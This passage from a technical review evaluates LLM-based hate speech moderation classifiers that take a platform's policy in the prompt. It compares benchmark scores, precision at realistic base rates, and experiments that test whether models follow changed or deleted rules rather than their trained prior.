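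With three policies per prompt, a score of 46.3% would mean an accuracy of only 77% on each. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies its prompts contained, so outsiders can't convert the score into accuracy per policy. Errors probably also cluster on difficult texts, which would raise the share of texts with no errors.

The 46.3% multi-policy accuracy also can't be compared with the 82.9% F1 score, because F1 doesn't count permitted content that the model correctly leaves alone, while multi-policy accuracy does. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model becomes half as accurate when it has more policies to apply.

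Comparisons within a column are more informative. The safeguard training raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 percentage points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, but F1 on the 2022 set by only 2.5 and 4.2 points. It seems to help most when a model has to distinguish between several policies. The smaller safeguard model roughly matches gpt-5-thinking on multi-policy accuracy, despite being smaller.

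The 2022 set is the same 1,680 texts that Meta used to test Llama Guard and Google used to test ShieldGemma. OpenAI labelled them, and for this test it also supplied its own internal policies, adapting one to reflect later changes. The 82.9% is therefore evidence that the models can apply OpenAI's rules, which may well have been in their training data, and weaker evidence that they can apply a policy written by someone else. For ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, OpenAI used a short prompt written by hand, and gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than either safeguard model.

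OpenAI warns in the same document that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks, but gives no scores for such a classifier, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The document also has rows labelled "hate" and "extremism", but these measure the safety of the models' own answers when used as chatbots, not how well they classify content. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score of 0.923 for extremism is the share of its answers that were not unsafe when OpenAI gave it difficult conversations on the subject. A model could refuse every request for propaganda and still be poor at recognising propaganda in a post. OpenAI advises against using the safeguard models as chatbots and ran these tests in case someone does. The document has no separate classification score for hate speech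 or extremism.

### Tests by outside researchers

In 2026 other researchers began to test gpt-oss-safeguard on policies that OpenAI had not written. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding of these tests, uses 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation comes with custom policies, and the model has to list exactly which rules the conversation violates. The ten subject areas include discrimination, content moderation, fraud and privacy.

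At the easiest level, a policy has about 16 rules that a model can check independently. The next level raises the average to about 29 by adding exceptions, which can cancel a violation, and conditional rules, which can turn permitted behaviour into a violation. The table shows how often each model got the whole list right.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With exceptions and conditions, one rule per run |
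|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 28.4% |

Scores in the middle column collapse partly because a longer list of rules gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If errors were independent, the larger safeguard model's 38.6% would imply an accuracy of about 94% per rule, and it would still have got about 18% of the longer policies entirely right. It got only 2% right, so the exceptions and conditions must have caused much of the drop. Zhang and colleagues also found that, among rules marked as violated by either the model or the reference labels, the two disagreed on 18% at the easiest level and 52% at the next.

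Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant context grouped with it, may help. When the researchers did this, the larger safeguard model's score recovered to 42.3% (last column). The model could apply many of the exceptions once someone had worked out which rules they affected. This method requires a separate run for every rule, or about 29 runs per conversation.

Even GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword without checking who was speaking, and treated a remark as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. Models also applied exceptions too readily, based on a single phrase that resembled the exception's condition. A classifier must avoid both mistakes to apply a policy that allows quoting hate speech to condemn it.

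These scores probably understate accuracy slightly, because a single wrong reference label makes a fully correct answer count as a failure. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models voted on each label. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the results.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports much better results on a simpler task. On a set of human-verified examples that wasn't specific to hate speech, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached an F1 of 0.900 and an accuracy of 0.919, with precision and recall both about 0.90. The results are probably better than those in *SafePyramid* because the task was to give one overall verdict rather than identify every violated rule. An overall verdict may be enough for a platform that only needs to know whether to send a post to a reviewer, but a platform that must tell users which rule they broke needs a classifier that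 can identify the rule.

Neither test shows how accuracy changes as hateful posts become less explicit. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, the general model from which OpenAI made the smaller safeguard model. Gpt-oss-20b recognised 78.7% of openly hostile posts but only 48.9% of posts that presented hostility as a reasoned argument. In the last of the benchmark's four tiers, it recognised 10.7%. All the general models used the same standard prompt, so the result doesn't show whether a policy that expressly forbade such arguments would have helped. Some platforms would also want to permit some of these posts, in which case leaving them up would be correct.

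### Zentropi's hate and violence results

In May 2026, Zentropi published the most direct comparison of policy-as-prompt classifiers on hate speech, covering 18 models. Each model received a post and a policy. The table below shows some of the hate speech and violence scores.

| Model | Hate: precision | Hate: recall | Hate: F1 | Violence: precision | Violence: recall | Violence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
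| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| CoPE-B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CoPE-A | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

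On hate speech, models designed to apply any given policy perform much better than Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, almost entirely because they are more precise. Llama Guard 4 finds as many violations as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but 44% of its flags are wrong, compared with 19% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. This is consistent with Llama Guard 4 recognising hateful content in general but missing the limits that a particular policy sets.

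Violence is harder for every model in the table. Llama Guard 4 flags far too much, while ShieldGemma flags almost nothing. Zentropi doesn't give the size of the violence test, but the recall figures for all 18 models fit a set with only 39 violating posts. ShieldGemma's scores match those of a model that flagged five posts, two of them correctly. On a set this small, the difference between CoPE-A and CoPE-B is meaningless. CoPE-B's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, about 31 violations found against 22, is more substantial but still imprecise.

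The results say little about violent extremism, because recognising a threat is not the same as recognising praise for a designated organisation.

CoPE's position in the table also calls for caution because the test belongs to its maker, Zentropi. The posts and policies are new to the model, but they come from the same internal dataset as its training material, and Zentropi revised the labels using language models. If this process treats borderline posts in a consistent way, CoPE, unlike its competitors, has had a chance to learn it. The advantage can't be overwhelming, if there is one, since GPT-5.4 beats CoPE-B on hate speech.

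On toxic speech, CoPE-B scores 0.80 and GPT-5.4 scores only 0.58, because GPT-5.4 has perfect recall but a precision of 0.41. Chakrabarti and colleagues had defined toxicity narrowly in their earlier work, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. A model that applied the everyday meaning of "toxic" would flag many posts outside this definition and get scores like GPT-5.4's. CoPE-B may score higher because it is better at following an unusual definition or because it is more familiar with this one.

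### Whether reasoning improves accuracy

CoPE-B answers in a single token and scores slightly higher on hate speech than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons first. Since these models differ in many other ways, comparing one model at two levels of reasoning effort is a better test of whether reasoning helps. In Zentropi's test, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.83 on hate speech with low effort and 0.86 with the default. On violence, the scores were 0.51 and 0.54.

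*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for NVIDIA's guard model, which can run with or without reasoning. Its average F1 on two custom-policy tests was 0.85 either way, just above IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 at 0.83. The tests cover many kinds of policy, and reasoning didn't consistently raise scores across them.

Reasoning improves accuracy more when rules interact. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort and found little difference on independent rules. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, very high effort added 5.5 percentage points on a score that allows some near misses. It added 14.5 points when the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. A reasoning model may therefore add little for a platform with a short,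 self-contained hate speech rule but could help more with a policy as intricate as Meta's.

### The same model at 0.91 and 0.81

CoPE-A scored 0.81 on hate speech in Zentropi's 2026 table. In the 2025 paper, Chakrabarti and colleagues reported 0.91 for CoPE-A and 0.87 for GPT-4o. CoPE-A hadn't changed between the tests, so the difference in its scores must come mainly from the posts, policies or labels.

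CoPE-A's recall barely changed between the old test and the new one, from 93% to 94%, but its precision fell from 89% to 71%. For every 100 violating posts, it wrongly flagged about 11 non-violating posts on the old test and 38 on the new one. ShieldGemma, which appears in both tables, shows the same pattern, with recall of 98% on both tests and precision falling from 68% to 56%.

Two unrelated models thus became less precise by similar amounts without missing more violations. The relabelling may have changed some posts from violations to permitted content, so that correct flags became false positives. Or the new test may have more permitted posts that resemble hate speech, or policies with more exceptions. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Changing the test moved CoPE-A's score by 10 points, more than the 7 points that separate GPT-5.4 from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b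 on the newer test. Comparing F1 scores from different tests is therefore close to useless, even when the tests come from the same company and cover the same subject.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also ran their models on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. This offers a partial check because Zentropi didn't write the labels.

| Model | F1 on Zentropi's 2025 hate speech set | F1 on Ethos |
|---|---|---|
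| CoPE-A | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 80% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 73% | 74% |

CoPE-A leads Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on Zentropi's set and by one point on Ethos. The Ethos result shows that CoPE-A also works on data other than Zentropi's own. Chakrabarti and colleagues take it as a sign that CoPE generalises well to a policy unlike those it was trained on. But two guard models with fixed taxonomies did almost as well, so Ethos evidently doesn't require a model to follow an unusual policy and mostly tests agreement with a common idea of hate speech.

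CoPE's lead could be larger on Zentropi's own test data than on Ethos because CoPE follows policies better, which Ethos can't measure, or because it has learned how Zentropi labels posts. A fair test would need custom policies and labels from people with no connection to any of the models.

### Platform policies and missed violations

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test closer to real platform rules, extracting over 1,000 rules from more than 150 official policies, including those of Instagram, X, Reddit and YouTube. For each rule, a language model with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke it. The team then had these examples rewritten to comply with the rule while staying on the same topic. They tested 19 guard models, including versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma but not gpt-oss-safeguard.

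Excluding the adversarial examples, the models missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged permitted posts. On the social media policies, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479. Given 1,000 violating and 1,000 permitted posts, a model with these scores would catch 479 violations, miss 521, and wrongly flag about 204 permitted posts. Kang and colleagues call this a conservative bias, although a false positive rate of about 20% is still high for the users affected.

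This differs from Zentropi's hate speech results, where ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 had high recall and low precision, probably because the social media average covers many kinds of violation, some of them unlike those guard models are trained on. On Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Whether a guard model flags too much or too little depends partly on how closely the platform's rule resembles one it was trained on.

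Newer versions of Llama Guard didn't always do better on hate speech. The average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, as Meta widened the model's coverage. But the hate speech score fell from 0.777 in Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 in Llama Guard 4. The examples are synthetic, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real posts, but a platform that upgrades its model should still rerun its own hate speech test.

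### Languages other than English

Nearly all the results for custom hate speech policies are for English. Zentropi has optimised CoPE-B for US English and warns that it may do worse elsewhere. OpenAI publishes scores for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they are for a translated general-knowledge exam. The larger model scores 84.4% in French and 60.2% in Yoruba at high reasoning effort. It will probably also moderate posts less accurately in Yoruba than in French, but the exam doesn't measure this.

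Guard models with fixed taxonomies can miss a large share of toxic prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had about 95% precision on two multilingual sets of prompts, but its recall was 58% on the first and 29% on the second, which consists of real toxic prompts. A newer guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, reached 77% recall on the second set, so low recall isn't inherent to the method. Singh and colleagues report that NVIDIA's model had an average F1 of 0.854 over seven multilingual tests, level with the best earlier model.

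Such averages can hide failures in particular languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that moderation systems work substantially better in English. One dataset it covers, AfriHate, has posts in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the local culture. Performance on it depended heavily on the language. Many people also mix languages in one sentence or write one language in another's script, and most safety tests contain no text of this kind.

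### Ordinary posts and rare violations

Most of these tests contain far more hate speech than a real platform does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) avoided this by taking representative samples of all tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets under Twitter's hateful conduct policy. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 0.025% were violent hate speech.

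The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a written definition of hate speech with examples and asked it to classify each tweet. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. Older classifiers, trained on labelled posts, had the same trade-off, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Their false alarms came mostly from abusive or profane tweets that didn't attack a protected group. Performance was especially poor for non-European languages, and it was worse for English than for several other European languages.

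Some of this error comes from the labels, because no classifier can match every annotator when they disagree about what a policy means. The annotators were trained native speakers, but their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that the older classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at labelling them as hateful or not. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human reviewers could find many of them by starting with those. GPT-5.1 gave only yes or no answers, which can't be used to rank tweets. Policy-as-prompt classifiers that output a violation probability could in principle rank posts too, but the researchers didn't test any.

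Precision is low largely because hate speech is rare. On Zentropi's hate speech test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 87% recall and 81% precision. If a classifier with the same recall and an assumed false positive rate of 5% checked 100,000 posts, 1% of them violating, it would make 870 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

The problem is worse at the rates Tonneau and colleagues measured. The table uses the same recall and false positive rate for 100,000 posts at each rate.

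| Share of posts that violate the policy | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 870 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.60% (French tweets) | 522 | 4,970 | 9.5% |
| 0.29% (average of eight languages) | 252 | 4,986 | 4.8% |
| 0.11% (Portuguese tweets) | 96 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

An equally skilled classifier would be five times as precise in French as in Portuguese, simply because French tweets contained more hate speech.

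The result depends heavily on the assumed 5% false positive rate. At 0.5%, the classifier would make only 495 wrong flags in the first row, and 64% of its flags would be right. Neither OpenAI nor Zentropi reports a false positive rate for hate speech, so a platform would have to measure it on a large sample of its own permitted posts. Among 300 permitted posts, a classifier with a 0.5% rate would make 1.5 wrong flags on average and one with a 1% rate would make three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

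## Experiments that change the policy and keep the content the same

A classifier can score well on a labelled test by following its trained prior instead of the policy. To check whether it uses the policy, researchers keep the content the same, change the policy, and see whether the verdict changes when it should.

Only a few of these experiments concern hate speech, mainly a study from eBay and a benchmark called GMP. The others use rules for chatbots, AI agents or banks. They show how models treat written rules in general, but a rule about hate speech could be easier or harder to follow.

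### Why accuracy can't separate the policy from the prior

In *Alignment Inertia*, the eBay study, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, whether a platform should remove or allow each of 500 posts, without giving it a policy. The published rates imply that its answers matched the labels for a strict civility policy on 421 posts (84%) and the labels for a permissive policy on only 269 (54%). Llama would therefore score 84% on the strict policy even if it ignored that policy completely. The difference between the two scores reflects how close each policy is to Llama's prior and doesn't measure its ability to follow either.

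A model can also score well on some test sets without using the policy. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, audited seven public tests of rule compliance and judged that four could not show whether a detector uses the rules. One of the four was DynaBench, which tests custom policies on 543 conversations. A simple word-counting model that never received the policies ranked a violating conversation above a permitted one 98% of the time. The same kind of model was near chance when the researchers fitted it to DynaBench's training data, so the shortcut is specific to the test conversations. Even so, a high score on DynaBench is weak evidence that a model read the policy.

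A better measure uses only the posts on which policy and prior conflict. For each post *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the model's verdict with no policy, *m*(*x*) its verdict with the policy, and *y*(*x*) the correct label under that policy. The conflicts are the set

*D* = {*x* : *b*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*)}

and the override rate is the share of them that the model gets right once it has the policy:

override rate = |{*x* in *D* : *m*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)}| ÷ |*D*|

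A model that ignores the policy scores 0 because its verdicts never change. But a model that reverses every verdict scores 1, so the test also has to measure how often the model keeps verdicts that were already right.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, combines the two requirements. It pairs two policies that call for opposite verdicts on the same image and gives credit only if the model is right under both. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets half of the individual verdicts right but no pairs.

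### The eBay override study

Barreto and colleagues tested the general-purpose models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They chose models with public weights because a commercial provider may add hidden instructions, whose effects could be mistaken for a prior learned in training. The posts came from a public dataset and included 150 that annotators had labelled as hate speech, 200 as offensive and 150 as neither.

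After the run with no policy, each model judged the same posts under two hate speech policies. The permissive one removes a post only if it "explicitly dehumanizes people based on protected characteristics", and it allows slurs without dehumanising intent. The restrictive one removes slurs, derogatory language and anything that could be considered offensive or disrespectful, regardless of intent, and ends with the instruction "When in doubt, remove." The researchers wrote both after seeing the models' answers from the first run, so that one would be looser than the prior and the other stricter.

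They counted conflicts differently from the definition above. For the permissive policy, a conflict was any post the model had removed when it had no policy, and for the restrictive policy, it was any post the model had allowed without one.

Llama removed 373 of the 500 posts when it had no policy. Under the permissive policy, it changed 190 of those answers (50.9%) to "allow". It had allowed the other 127 posts, and under the restrictive policy it changed 61 of those answers (48.0%) to "remove". Mistral changed a larger share of its answers, 73.4% under the permissive policy and 58.1% under the restrictive one.

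Most of the unchanged answers were far enough from the threshold that a small adjustment to it would not change them. Llama's average probability for its unchanged answers was 80.4% under the permissive policy and 87.6% under the restrictive one. Mistral's averages were 63.4% and 94.7%.

Barreto and colleagues conclude that a platform can put its policy in the prompt correctly and still fail to enforce it on a predictable share of posts. They also found that Llama changed its answers least often on the worst content. Under the permissive policy, it changed 67.0% of its answers on offensive posts but only 23.3% on hate speech.

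### Which of the unchanged answers were mistakes

An unchanged answer is a mistake only if the two policies require different answers. In the labels the researchers used for fine-tuning, hate speech violates both policies, offensive posts violate only the restrictive policy, and all other posts are permitted by both. By these labels, Llama was right to keep removing hate speech under the permissive policy and to keep allowing harmless posts under the restrictive one.

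The published rates for each class of post are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts. The last two columns below include only the answers that the model should have changed, according to the labels.

| Model and policy | Counted as conflicts | Changed | Change required by the labels | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, permissive | 373 | 190 (50.9%) | 227 | 156 (68.7%) |
| Llama, restrictive | 127 | 61 (48.0%) | 28 | 24 (85.7%) |
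| Mistral, permissive | 414 | 304 (73.4%) | 265 | 222 (83.8%) |
| Mistral, restrictive | 86 | 50 (58.1%) | 14 | 13 (92.9%) |

By this count, both models follow the policy considerably more often than the headline figures suggest. The prior still matters, since Llama kept removing 71 of the 227 posts (31%) it should have released. The restrictive policy produced too few real conflicts for a firm estimate for either model.

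The models also changed many answers they should have kept. Under the restrictive policy, Llama removed 37 of the 99 harmless posts it had previously allowed, and Mistral removed 37 of 72. Under the permissive policy, Llama released 34 of 146 hate speech posts, and Mistral released 82 of 149. Mistral's higher override rate may partly be a response to how strict the policy sounds overall.

The labels are only a rough guide, however, because the annotators sorted posts into general classes without seeing either policy. A post they labelled as hate speech may contain a slur without dehumanising anyone, and the permissive policy would allow it. A post they labelled as neither hateful nor offensive might still be disrespectful enough to break the restrictive policy. Exact override rates would require relabelling the 500 posts under each policy.

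The same problem affects the fine-tuning results. Barreto and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune each model on 1,500 examples labelled under the target policy. The share of changed answers rose in one case and fell in three. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to the policy. The last column of the next table shows the share of answers a model would have changed if it had matched every label.

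| Model and policy | Changed, policy in prompt only | Changed after fine-tuning | Changed if every answer matched the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama, restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral, permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Mistral, restrictive | 58.1% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

The fine-tuned models come close to the last column in every row, which suggests that they had largely learned the labels. The one case with a published breakdown supports this, though in the other cases errors in opposite directions could produce similar totals. After fine-tuning for the restrictive policy, Llama removed 5 of the 99 harmless posts, down from 37, and still changed 22 of the 28 answers that needed changing. Its correct answers on these 127 posts rose from 86 to 116, even though the study's measure of override success fell by 26.7 percentage points.

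There is also some doubt about the no-policy baseline, because the paper prints one prompt for both hate speech and medical misinformation, and it is worded as a request to review a "health claim". This may be an error in the appendix. If the researchers used this prompt for the hate speech posts, it could help explain why Llama removed 51 of the 150 posts that annotators had labelled as neither hateful nor offensive. The measured prior would then differ from Llama's ordinary judgement of a post.

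### Larger models and other ways of varying the rules

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on more than 20 general models, including much larger ones. It applied the rules of four imaginary platforms to 2,000 texts. Each rule forbids a type of behaviour towards a type of target, and anything a platform doesn't forbid is allowed. For example, one platform, a news livestream, forbids hate based on nationality but permits insults based on gender, while another, an esports chat, does the reverse.

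The models had particular trouble when a rule became more permissive, the same kind of change that showed Llama's prior most clearly in the eBay data. Grok-3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did best. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of reclaimed slurs, similarly found that adding definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions.

The GMP labels could contain some of the prior that this kind of test is meant to detect. Three language models labelled the texts, and human experts decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. If two of those models labelled a permitted insult as a violation because of that prior, the benchmark would mark a model that followed the rule as wrong.

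*FlexGuard* (2026) covers harmful content in general and varies how strict the standard is. On prompts, the guard model Qwen3Guard did best under the strict standard, and its F1 fell by 19.2% under the loose one, even with a separate threshold chosen for each level of strictness. GPT-5's F1 differed by more than 8% between its best and worst levels. Some of Qwen3Guard's drop may be mechanical, because a looser standard leaves fewer violations, which tends to lower precision. But the result gives platforms little reason to think they can adjust the threshold instead of changing the policy.

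Newer models do respond to a change of policy in at least one setting. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave models records of AI agents' actions and either a strict or a lenient safety policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts of four small commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly all the changes were in the right direction, from "unsafe" to "safe".

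Weng and colleagues also ran identical prompts several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. Rewriting a policy without altering its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the chance level, so a changed verdict does not prove that the model responded to the change in the rule. The eBay study does not report repeated runs of identical prompts, and some of the changes it counted may be noise.

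### Deleting only the violated rule

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) used a more direct test. It took conversations that violated a rule in a list and deleted only that rule. The conversations no longer violated any rule on the list, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". A forum could run the same test by deleting its rule against slurs and keeping its rules against threats and spam. A post whose only violation was a slur should then pass.

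After the rule that made a conversation unsafe was removed from the policy, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained specifically to take custom policies, did so in only 36%.

The researchers also deleted the entire policy, and all three models then answered "safe" almost every time. DynaGuard evidently needs some rules in its prompt to flag a conversation, but often they don't have to include the relevant one. It may have learned that when a prompt contains a list of rules and a suspicious conversation, there is usually a violation.

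DynaGuard was nevertheless better at finding violations when the policy was complete. Its F1 was 56.6%, compared with 26.9% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning and 55.1% with reasoning. DynaGuard would have ranked first in an accuracy table, which would not have shown its weakness on deleted rules.

Li and colleagues argue that training DynaGuard on policies weakened its ability to reason about them. Their data can't establish this, because they compared an 8-billion-parameter guard with a general model half its size. They would need to test the same model before and after the training.

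They also shuffled the rules. Unless a policy gives earlier rules priority, their order shouldn't affect the verdict. DynaGuard's verdicts were consistent across orders 86.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% with the original order to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B was consistent 79.6% of the time without reasoning and 89.1% with reasoning, and its accuracy with reasoning barely changed. A platform that uses a model like DynaGuard could therefore change its enforcement just by rearranging its policy document.

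None of these tests was specific to hate speech. Zhang and colleagues point out that many DynaBench rules are instructions for a chatbot, such as a ban on emojis. Without a rule to apply, a model would probably still flag a slur but not an emoji, so deleting a hate speech rule might change even fewer verdicts.

### Repeating the test on LPG

Li and colleagues built LPG, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, to fix these faults. In training, they paired each conversation with a freshly drawn and shuffled list of rules, and LPG had to give the number of any rule the conversation violated. LPG reasons in ten internal steps without writing them out as text, so it is much faster than a model that writes out its reasoning. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%.

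They published deletion rates for the other models but not for LPG. Sadhu and colleagues supplied LPG's rates in their August 2026 audit. They gave LPG 200 violating cases from areas such as finance, health privacy and data protection, each with a list containing the rule it violated and four irrelevant rules. LPG flagged 182 of the cases. The table shows what happened to those 182 verdicts when the researchers altered the list.

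| Change to the list of rules | Verdicts that changed to "safe" | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the violated rule | 44.5% | All should change |
| Replace it with a version that permits the conduct | 7.1% | All should change |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% | None should change |

LPG gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time when only the order of the rules changed, so its training seems to have made it largely insensitive to rule order. It also correctly identified the position of the violated rule in 91% to 95% of cases. But it mostly kept its verdict when that rule's text changed to permit the conduct. LPG can therefore identify the right rule without basing its verdict on the rule's content.

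The replacement rules were deliberately close to the originals. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Using simplified checks on a dormant personal account with $2,500 breaks this rule, but using them on a dormant institutional account with the same balance doesn't. The replacement swaps the two limits, which reverses both verdicts.

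Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of four cases like this, each crossing two rules with two scenarios. A model that ignored the rule would get exactly two of the four right every time. Random guessing would get all four right in 6.25% of sets (½⁴). LPG got all four right in 1.0% of sets, and Llama-3.1-8B in none when it had to answer in one token. When the same Llama model reasoned step by step, it got all four right in 74.4% of a sample of 40 sets.

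These tests require a model to find a number in the rule and compare it with one in the scenario. If a model fails to do this in a single token, the cause may be poor arithmetic as much as a strong prior. Poor arithmetic could also explain why the replacement changed so few verdicts. Hate speech policies rarely contain numbers, so the 44.5% from simple deletion is probably more relevant to them than the 7.1%.

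In the audit, LPG ranked a violating DynaBench conversation above a permitted one 91% of the time with no policy in the prompt, but only 68% with the correct policy and 69% with a policy from an unrelated case. Sadhu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to LPG's limit of 1,024 tokens, since a long policy pushes out part of the conversation. Even so, LPG did no better with the correct policy than with an unrelated one.

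### Training on cases where only the policy differs

One response is to train on the same kind of contrast the tests use, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did with contradictory labels for CoPE. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) applied a similar idea to AI agents. An agent that emails a document, for instance, may comply with one company's policy and violate another's.

The dataset has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and each policy has between 1 and 100 rules. In some examples, the researchers kept the agent's actions the same and changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy. In others, they kept the policy and changed what the agent did. They also reordered and renumbered rules without changing their meaning. After a first round of training on these examples, they rewarded the model for listing exactly the rules that the agent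 had violated.

| Model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's own test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each do better on the test that resembles their own training data, so the gain from AdaGuard's method may not carry over to policies from other sources. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated which part of the training produced the gain. They also report only ordinary accuracy, not how often AdaGuard classifies the same content correctly under both versions of a policy, which would show more clearly whether the training had its intended effect.

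### No direct test of gpt-oss-safeguard on hate speech

No published study appears to have measured how often gpt-oss-safeguard overrides its prior when a hate speech policy changes. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who rewrote policies around invented concepts. The larger safeguard model listed exactly the right violated rules in 0.2% of cases under these policies, and GPT-5.5 did so in 12.9%. The safeguard model's figure rose to 8.0% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time.

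These scores are what one would expect from a model that relies on familiar categories, but they don't measure its prior, because the test has no run without a policy to show the model's default labels. The rewritten policies are also longer, with 33 rules on average, and a model could fail because the invented terms are hard to track. Even the scores for one rule at a time should be interpreted with care, since Sadhu and colleagues found that the wording of a rule in this benchmark often predicts whether the conversation violates it.

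Results from the smaller models may not carry over to gpt-oss-safeguard either. The eBay study used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the rule-deletion tests used models with 4 to 8 billion. Both safeguard models are larger and reason before they answer. Reasoning helped in both the deletion tests and the bank-style cases, so the safeguard models might well do better, but that is an untested guess.

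A platform could run this kind of experiment on a few hundred of its own posts. It would collect the model's verdicts with no policy, with the current policy and with an edited version, and have people label the posts under both versions of the policy. It would then count the verdicts that should have changed but didn't, and those that changed but shouldn't have. Running each prompt several times would show how many of the changes were due to chance.

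## Experiments on how a hate speech definition is worded

A platform may want to reword its policy without changing what the policy forbids. The policy author can add examples, reorder the clauses, or tell the model what to check before it answers. The experiments in this section were meant to keep the standard the same and vary only the guidance. That is hard to guarantee, because an added example often decides a case that the original text left open.

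### A disputed definition as the test policy

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Annotators in an earlier project had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic under the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body.

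The short core of the definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and lists people, property, community institutions and religious facilities as possible targets. An explanatory text follows with eleven examples, including Holocaust denial, claims that Jews control the media or the economy, and holding Jews collectively responsible for Israel's actions.

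Several examples in the IHRA definition concern Israel, and critics object to them on free speech grounds. The most contested example is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour, which critics say is not antisemitic. Supporters of including such examples argue that people sometimes target Israel as a stand-in for Jews. IHRA's text exempts criticism of Israel similar to that levelled at any other country. The US State Department and numerous universities have adopted the definition.

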